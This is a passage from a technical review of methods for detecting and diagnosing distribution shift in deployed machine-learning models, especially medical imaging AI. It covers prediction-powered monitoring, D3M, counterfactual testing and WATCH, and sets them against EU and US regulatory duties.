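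The cause matters because repairs differ. If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, a team can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. It multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a patient to whom the model gives a 50 percent chance of disease. If prevalence has fallen from 10 to 2 percent, the corrected probability is

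$$\frac{0.5\times\frac{0.02}{0.10}}{0.5\times\frac{0.02}{0.10}+0.5\times\frac{0.98}{0.90}}\approx 0.16.$$

The same correction can make predictions worse after a different kind of shift. Suppose a new camera takes duller photographs, and the model gives every patient a lower probability of disease as a result. A method that uses only these outputs would estimate that the disease has become rarer. The correction would then lower ill patients' probabilities even further, and the model would miss more of them.

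Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that distinguishes prevalence shifts, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two without target labels:

1. Run KS tests on the model's outputs and an MMD test on image features, and continue only if they detect a shift.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the labelled source images so that they have this prevalence.
4. Compare image features again. If the difference is no longer significant, conclude that only the prevalence has changed.
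5. If it is still significant, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that the prevalence has changed as well.

The procedure was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 test images (or 250 mammography exams), it correctly identified 91 percent of prevalence shifts, 87 percent of covariate shifts and 75 percent of mixed shifts.

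Step 4 of the procedure wrongly treats a non-significant difference as no difference. With few images, the test is weak and can make a mixed shift look like a pure change in prevalence, so the team would apply the simple correction when it should not. The procedure also cannot identify concept shift. If a clinic changes its camera and its grading scale together, the procedure can at best detect the camera change. Roschewitz and colleagues add that it cannot tell whether a covariate shift comes from new equipment or new patients, and they suggest using recorded data about both to find out. Even a correct diagnosis does not show whether the shift is malignant, since any of these kinds of shift can be harmless.

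How much does the right repair matter? Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, measured this in a flight simulator. A model estimated from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre of the runway and in which direction it was heading. One monitor tested the images for a shift and another tested the outputs. The researchers either added noise to the images, as a failing camera would, or moved the aircraft to an unfamiliar airport. The matching repair was a new camera for the noise, and retraining with extra weight on recent images for the airport. The table gives the model's mean squared error, averaged over 100 trials:

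| | Failing camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| No repair | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining with equal weights | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Repair meant for the other problem | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Matching repair | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Installing a new camera barely helped at the new airport. For the failing camera, however, the mismatched repair worked better than ordinary retraining, so a wrong diagnosis isn't always worse than none. Replacing the failing camera restored performance almost completely, as expected, because the simulation represented a new camera by removing the noise.

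The diagnosis depended on which monitor raised an alarm first. Noise set off the image monitor after about 16 steps and the output monitor after about 26, so a team that checked only after both alarms had gone off could not have told the causes apart. Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitors with scheduled maintenance, which applied every repair at fixed intervals. The monitored aircraft never crashed, while those on scheduled maintenance crashed an average of 3.5 to 5.6 times per simulated lifetime. But the simulation had no benign shifts, so the comparison leaves out the cost of unnecessary repairs.

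### Two stages for digital health

Dolin and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in a procedure for medical AI. The first stage tests for a shift. If it finds one, the second stage tests whether performance has dropped, either by more than a tolerance or below a fixed specification. If it has, the team monitoring the model looks for the patient groups most affected by the drop, collects more labels from them and recalibrates the model.

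This order saves labels, but it can miss malignant shifts. If the shift test detects 70 percent of them, the performance test would detect 80 percent, and the two are independent, the procedure detects only 56 percent. A shift test that uses only inputs may miss a concept shift entirely. Dolin and colleagues therefore include a test on inputs and labels together, but a team with those labels can test performance directly. The procedure also gives little protection against false alarms when a benign shift is real, because the shift test then triggers the performance test. It is safer to label a small random sample at all times and to increase it after a shift alarm.

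Their second stage also tests whether the joint distribution of inputs and correctness has changed, where correctness is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This test can reveal that a model has become worse for one group and better for another while its average accuracy stayed the same. But it also rejects if the model has improved, or if only the mix of patients has changed, so a rejection does not establish harm.

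Dolin and colleagues prefer this approach to models that update themselves continually. Such models need frequent labels, and they can adapt to noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. They also make it harder to tell later which version made a mistake.

### From an alarm to corrective action

A manufacturer of medical AI in the European Union cannot treat an alarm as a purely statistical matter. Koch and colleagues describe how a shift test on retinal images would fit into the duties under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Article 83 requires the manufacturer to run a surveillance system that monitors the device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. As part of this system, the manufacturer would regularly compare images from clinics with the validation images. An alarm would then lead to the following steps:

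1. The manufacturer starts the process in its surveillance plan, usually within a system for corrective and preventive action.
2. It looks for the root cause, such as a change in patients or technology.
3. It updates its analysis of benefits and risks, asking whether clinics still use the device as intended and whether the shift could lower performance.
4. If it finds corrective action necessary, it takes that action and informs the authorities and the notified body, the independent organisation that assesses the device.
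5. It documents the shift, the investigation and any measures, even if the device needed no correction.

The three verdicts fit into the third step. A malignant verdict is a strong reason for corrective action, and a benign verdict supports leaving the device as it is. An undetermined verdict supports neither, so the manufacturer should record how many labels it still needs and how it will protect patients until it has them. Koch and colleagues recommend trying the shift tests on a real device's past shifts before relying on them. This trial could also show how many alarms the manufacturer would have to investigate.

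### European and American rules in 2026

The MDR requires surveillance but does not prescribe a shift test or a number of labels. The European Commission proposed reforming the regulation in December 2025. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, reports that the committee largely kept the proposal but added some changes.

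Article 72 of the EU's AI Act separately obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the deadlines to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas and to August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only bought time. For now, manufacturers of medical AI in Europe work mainly under the MDR.

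In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their life cycle in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. The agency also accepts change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model. Such a plan could specify the verdict that triggers retraining and the labelled cases that the retrained model must pass. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, which asks for comments on monitoring after release, among other topics.

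The FDA is also seeking evidence from hospitals. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating devices in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to agree on how to notice failures and who has the authority to switch a device off.

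## Judging a shift when labels are few, late or missing

A clinic that waits months for expert grades would like to know from the photographs alone whether its model still works. Several methods are designed to estimate this, but all have the same limitation.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Take a model that answers yes or no, and imagine two clinics with identical patients and photographs. In the first clinic the model's answer is always right, and in the second it is always wrong. A monitor that sees no labels receives data from the same distribution in both, so

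$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{first clinic})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{second clinic}).$$

If the monitor gives a false alarm in at most 5 percent of clinics like the first, it detects at most 5 percent of the failures in clinics like the second. More photographs or a better statistic can't change this. The average confidence that Guan and Zhou recommend as a signal is also the same in both clinics.

The second clinic is far-fetched, but milder pairs are realistic, such as the retinal clinic before and after it switched to a stricter grading scale.

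A label-free method therefore has to assume something that rules out one clinic in each such pair. The usual assumption is covariate shift, under which any given image would still get the same grade. The risk in use is then

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right],$$

so a team can estimate it from old labelled images by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. This method is called importance weighting. It works only if every kind of image in Q also occurs in P. If the new clinic treats children and the old data include none, the argument about the two clinics applies again to the children. Unlabelled images cannot confirm the assumption either, because it concerns the labels.

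One true label would be enough to distinguish the two extreme clinics. Realistic pairs require more labels, and the first method below is designed to extract as much information as possible from each one.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

The prediction-powered risk monitoring of Zhang and colleagues uses two kinds of label. Experts supply a few true labels, and a second model supplies cheap ones for as many cases as the team likes. Suppose experts have graded n images, giving true labels $y_i$, and the second model has graded those images as well as N others. Its labels carry a tilde. The estimate of the risk is

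$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\eta\,\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\bigr].$$

The first term is the model's risk measured with the cheap labels. The second corrects it using the images that have both cheap and expert labels. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the cheap labels. When η = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average over expert labels.

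For example, suppose η is 1 and the retinal model has an error rate of 10 percent on 5,000 images, according to the cheap labels. On another 200 images, its error rate is 16 percent by the experts' grades and 11 percent by the cheap labels. The estimated error rate is 0.10 + 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.15.

If both sets of images come from the same distribution, the two terms that use the second model's labels cancel on average, whatever the quality of those labels, so the estimate is right on average for every η. To monitor over time, Zhang and colleagues average the estimates from all time steps so far and put them into the sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for fully labelled data. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below the team's chosen level, with no assumption about the second model or the kind of shift. The team can adjust η as it goes, as long as each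 value depends only on earlier data.

#### How many labels it saves

The saving depends on how well the cheap losses track the true ones. Let ρ be the correlation between them, and suppose that both average the same and that unlabelled images are plentiful. The variance of the estimate is then that of the ordinary average multiplied by

$$1+\eta^2-2\eta\rho,$$

which is smallest at η = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, each true label is worth almost three ordinary ones. Take a model with an observed error rate of 14 percent and a limit of 15. In a single check with the usual large-sample approximation, it takes about 4,600 ordinary labels to show that the model meets the limit, but about 1,700 with these cheap labels. With a correlation of 0.3 the best possible saving is only 9 percent, and a team that fixed η at 1 would make the estimate noisier than if it had ignored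 the cheap labels.

The sequential test reduces the gain somewhat because it has to allow for single estimates anywhere between −η and 1 + η, a wider range than for ordinary losses. Zhang and colleagues show that cheap labels lead to an earlier alarm only if the drop in variance outweighs the effect of this wider range.

Their experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, so the number of steps equals the number of true labels. On CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered test raised its alarm about 160 labels later, and the test with true labels alone raised its alarm about 200 labels later. An earlier label-free method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm in that period.

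In a second task, a small language model answered questions that became too hard for it after step 200. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with cheap labels and 530 with true labels alone. When GPT-4.1, a better labeller, supplied the cheap labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average, about a third fewer labels after the crossing than with true labels alone.

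These savings are modest, and the tests were lenient, allowing a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitored model can supply the substitute labels itself if the loss measures the model's confidence. On the noisy photographs, this raised the alarm at about step 760 instead of 790.

#### When the shift also affects the cheap labels

A new camera may well cause both models to make the same mistakes. Suppose the retinal model's error rate rises to 22 percent, but the second model flags only 4 percent of the grades as wrong. Among the expert-graded images, the second model also flags 4 percent, while the experts find 22 percent wrong, so the estimate is 0.04 + 0.22 − 0.04 = 0.22. The correction still works because the experts graded images from the new camera.

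The team loses precision when the estimated losses stop tracking the true ones, because they add noise. The method then lowers η. Zhang and colleagues found that with an inaccurate labeller, the adaptive version did about as well as the test on true labels alone, while the version with a fixed η sometimes did worse. They set η from the previous 60 steps, so after a sudden shift it will probably be too high for a while. This can delay the alarm, but the guarantee still holds.

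The correction fails if its expert grades come from before the shift. Suppose that on last year's images the true error rate was 13 percent and the estimate from cheap grades was 12 percent, so the correction is one point. If the estimate from cheap grades is now 4 percent, the correction raises it to only 5 percent, when the true rate is 22 percent. The correction can also fail if it is based on images that doctors chose to check instead of a random sample.

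When true labels arrive only at some steps, such as every tenth, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with Schirmer and colleagues' label-free bound. This bound assumes that an uncertainty score continues to separate high losses from low ones well enough. The combined version raised its alarm earlier than the test on true labels alone, but its guarantee now depends on that assumption. A team that can wait could instead pool every ten steps into one, so that each pooled step has a true label.

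### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues use no labels from the target distribution. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case, which can be easier than predicting the right answer. For instance, if the first model does badly on blurred photographs, the second only has to recognise blur.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train the error predictor on labelled source cases.
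2. On other labelled source cases, choose one cutoff for the true error and one for the predicted error. A case counts as high-error if its true error is above the first cutoff, and the monitor flags it if its predicted error is above the second. Among pairs of cutoffs for which at most 20 percent of flags are wrong, pick the pair that catches the most high-error cases.
3. In use, track the share of flagged cases and raise an alarm when it has risen too far.

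Write S = 1 for a flagged case and H for a high-error one. The share of high-error cases in use satisfies

$$Q(H)\ge Q(S=1)-Q(S=1,\text{not }H)\ge Q(S=1)-P(S=1,\text{not }H).$$

The first inequality always holds, because it only leaves out high-error cases that the monitor missed. The second holds only if false flags are no more common in use than they were in the source data. Suppose the monitor flagged 10 percent of source cases, with false flags making up 2 percent of all source cases, and now flags 25 percent of cases. If false flags still make up at most 2 percent of cases, at least 23 percent of cases have high errors. But if the new camera only makes easy photographs look difficult, the entire 15-point increase could be false flags.

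The monitor compares a time-uniform lower bound on this quantity with the share of source cases that it flagged correctly (8 percent in the example) plus a tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as the assumption holds. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on shifts for which they had labels. It held in about half of them, and in the others the share of false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point. A team could allow for that by adding one percentage point to the tolerance, but it couldn't detect a larger violation from the unlabelled data.

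Another weakness is that the monitor can miss failures caused by concept shift. If experts adopt a stricter scale and the photographs stay the same, the monitor flags exactly as many cases as before. The assumption still holds, because some former false flags have become correct ones, but it protects only against false alarms, not against missed failures.

#### Results with and without a good error predictor

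The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30 percent of the variance in the true errors of the tabular models. Tracking flags worked better than averaging the predicted errors. Across 7,273 simulated shifts in four tabular data sets, the flag monitor detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of the alarms were false.

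The comparison between the two monitors is not fully direct because they had different targets. A shift counted as harmful for a monitor if that same monitor would have raised an alarm when given the true errors. By this standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the flag monitor and 1,218 for the monitor based on the average.

The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The flag monitor detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, while monitoring the average of predicted errors detected 1 percent. About 2 percent of the flag monitor's alarms were false, so an alarm was good evidence of a harmful shift in this experiment.

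They also compared the flag monitor with Detectron, the test that Ginsberg and colleagues built on their disagreement-based definition of harm. On health survey data with 8,593 target cases, Detectron caught 98 percent of harmful shifts, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. The flag monitor caught 74 percent with 4 percent false alarms. Detectron also raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 trials on 1,000 cases without any shift. A properly calibrated test should rarely do that, so the set-up may have put Detectron at a disadvantage.

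### Disagreement among plausible models

Even a well-calibrated disagreement test can react to a benign shift, since the deployed model may be right wherever the others disagree with it. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that is meant to ignore such shifts. Unlike Detectron, it needs no training data once the model is in use and trains no new models. It works as follows:

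1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over its outputs, instead of a single set of outputs. Drawing from this distribution gives many alternative answers to the same case.
2. Take a held-out source sample of m cases and draw K sets of answers, 5,000 in the experiments. For each set, compute the share of cases on which it differs from the model's main answer, and keep the largest share:

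$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\ne\bar y_i\}.$$

3. Repeat this for 1,000 source samples to learn which values of φ are normal.
4. In use, compute φ for m unlabelled cases and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the source values.

If a batch of 50 patients gives a largest disagreement of 14 cases and the 90th percentile is 12, the monitor raises an alarm.

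#### What the theory supports

The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed, so it excludes concept shift. It also concerns an ideal version of the method that searches every model with low source error. If the true labelling rule is among these models, then whenever the deployed model gets worse, at least one of them, the true rule, must disagree with it more often than before.

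To use disagreement as evidence of failure, one needs to show that a rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues derive this for rises of at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and ε is an upper limit on the source error. But the disagreement rate is the probability of an event, so it cannot rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ. The condition therefore can never hold when the distributions differ, and the theory gives no assurance that an alarm means a loss of accuracy.

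The monitor can also miss a harmful shift. It compares the largest disagreement before and after the shift, and these may come from different rival models. One rival can therefore disagree far more than before while the maximum stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate then stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive. They recommend a more accurate base model, which leaves fewer rivals with large disagreements on the source data.

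Another weakness of the practical version is that all its alternative answers come from the same network, with only the last layer varying. If a new camera distorts the features the network extracts, the alternatives may agree on the same wrong answer.

#### Detection rates and how to read them

The benchmarks were shifts known to lower accuracy, and the intended false-alarm rate was 10 percent. The table gives the average share of harmful batches that each method detected:

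| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33 across training runs, so a team could easily end up with a monitor much worse than average.

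The averages also overstate how well the monitors would do in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues chose settings that kept false alarms low and detected the known harmful shifts most often. A team that doesn't know what shift is coming cannot tune its monitor that way. Nguyen and colleagues also left out training runs with a false-alarm rate above 10 percent on held-out source data. A hospital could do the same check before deployment, but it would have to discard the monitors that failed and train new ones.

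The evidence that D3M ignores benign shifts is thin because it comes mainly from one such shift, in the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The performance of a model that predicts death within 14 days hardly changed over several years, and D3M gave few alarms compared with other shift tests. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added increasing numbers of patients over 85, performance fell and D3M detected it about as well as the best alternatives.

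### Replaying observed changes on old data

Leest and colleagues' counterfactual model testing uses old labels in place of new ones. It takes the changes that engineers can observe, reproduces them in labelled reference data, and measures their effect on the model. This requires knowing what caused a change. In the earlier streaming service example, recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a database fault writes zeros.

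Two existing methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and keeps the old labels, as if only the recording had changed. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate of the F1 score was from the truth:

| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
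|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when the shift had the cause it assumes, but less accurate than assuming no change when the shift had the other cause. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

Counterfactual testing handles the causes separately:

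1. Use the pipeline's own logs to find what changed in the recording, such as the share of failed database lookups or the age of stored data.
2. Recreate these faults in the labelled reference records. If 30 percent of lookups now fail, erase the affected fields in 30 percent of the old records and fill them in as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect, such as country.
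4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the old labels.
5. Undo one fault and repeat, which estimates how much a repair would gain.

The reweighting assumes that the reference data cover the current population and that, among people with the same values of the unaffected variables, other features and outcomes are still distributed as they were. If listeners in every country start to cancel more often for a new reason, step 3 will not detect the change.

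In the streaming data with simulated missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 13 points when assuming no change and 5 with importance weighting. The average error for F1 was still almost 7 points, too large to tell whether a model is within a 5-point tolerance. For loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of F1 than the full method. These tests also assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. When several faults occurred at once, the estimation errors grew as more faults went unidentified.

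In week 6 of a simulated 12-week deployment, a lookup failed for many customers. The test correctly indicated that repairing it would gain little and that a wrong payment code mattered more. In week 8, the test missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of customers who cancelled had almost doubled since the week before, for unknown reasons, and labels would take 37 days to arrive.

The method covers one change that looks like concept shift. When a fault writes zeros for active listeners, the relation between the recorded inputs and the labels changes, although people behave as before. Recreating the fault reproduces that change. But the logs don't show a change in how real listening relates to cancelling.

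### Weighted conformal monitoring

If every case gets a label, even a late one, a monitor can use the labels to look for concept shift directly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on the conformal test martingales that Podkopaev and Ramdas used for comparison, which react to benign drift as readily as to harmful drift. The *WATCH* version adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm only if the labelled cases still don't fit.

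Each case gets a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as the distance between the prediction and the true value. The monitor compares the new score v with reference scores $v_i$:

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i>v\},$$

with ties, including the new case itself, broken at random. In the standard method all weights $w_i$ are equal. Prinster and colleagues give more weight to reference cases of the kinds that have become more common. If the weights are right and labels relate to inputs as before, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler bets that it is not, multiplying the wealth by 1 + b(p − 0.5) with b equal to −1, 0 or 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5 percent if the gambler is wrong.

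A second gambler bets on the inputs alone, and the combination suggests a cause. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where age is the only input:

- If the patients become somewhat younger, the input monitor detects it, the weights adapt, and there is no alarm.
- If they become much older than any in the reference data, weighting cannot compensate and the main monitor raises an alarm.
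- If a new microbe makes children sicker, the main monitor raises an alarm although the input monitor has detected nothing, which points to concept shift.

An earlier version of the paper omitted a necessary assumption from its theory. Prinster and colleagues have corrected this and report that the practical and experimental claims are unaffected.

The method has two drawbacks for judging whether a shift is malignant. First, the score requires the true label, so until labels arrive only the input monitor works, and that is an ordinary shift test. Second, the method tests a hypothesis about the distribution of scores that includes no performance requirement or tolerance. The gambler can bet on high values of p as well as low ones, so a model that has become much more accurate can also set off the alarm. Conversely, adapting to a covariate shift can hide a rise in the average error rate if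 the patients who have become more common were always hard for the model.

### Which method supports which verdict

Calling a shift benign requires an upper bound on the risk that is below the limit, as in the three-way rule of the previous section. Most of these methods do not produce an upper bound on the risk.

| Method | Labels needed from use | Can support a benign verdict | Can miss concept shift |
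|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few, at random | Yes | Only while labels are too few |
| Error prediction | None | No | Yes |
| D3M | None | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual testing | None, but old labels | Only if its assumptions hold | Yes, except for known recording faults |
| WATCH | One for each scored case | Not by itself | Only while labels are too few or late |

Prediction-powered monitoring can support a benign verdict because its estimate is unbiased under any shift. Zhang and colleagues' test uses only a lower bound on the risk in use, but the same mathematics also gives an upper bound. Amoukou and colleagues' flag monitor cannot provide an upper bound because it leaves out every high-error case it failed to flag. Counterfactual testing estimates the risk without an error margin. A team might therefore use it to decide whether to keep a model running until labels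 arrive, but should then check the estimate against those labels.

An alarm from error prediction or D3M is a good reason to label more cases. On the census data, the flag monitor's alarms were right so often that a clinic with similar results might reasonably have doctors review the model's answers straight away. The absence of an alarm from either method does not justify labelling fewer cases.

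Several label-free monitors running together can all miss the same concept shift, but even a small random sample of labels can reveal a large failure. Suppose a clinic fears that its model's error rate has jumped from 13 to 40 percent. It can have experts grade 50 random images and conclude that the rate has jumped if the model is wrong on 13 or more. This rule gives the wrong answer less than 2 percent of the time, whether the true rate is 13 or 40 percent.
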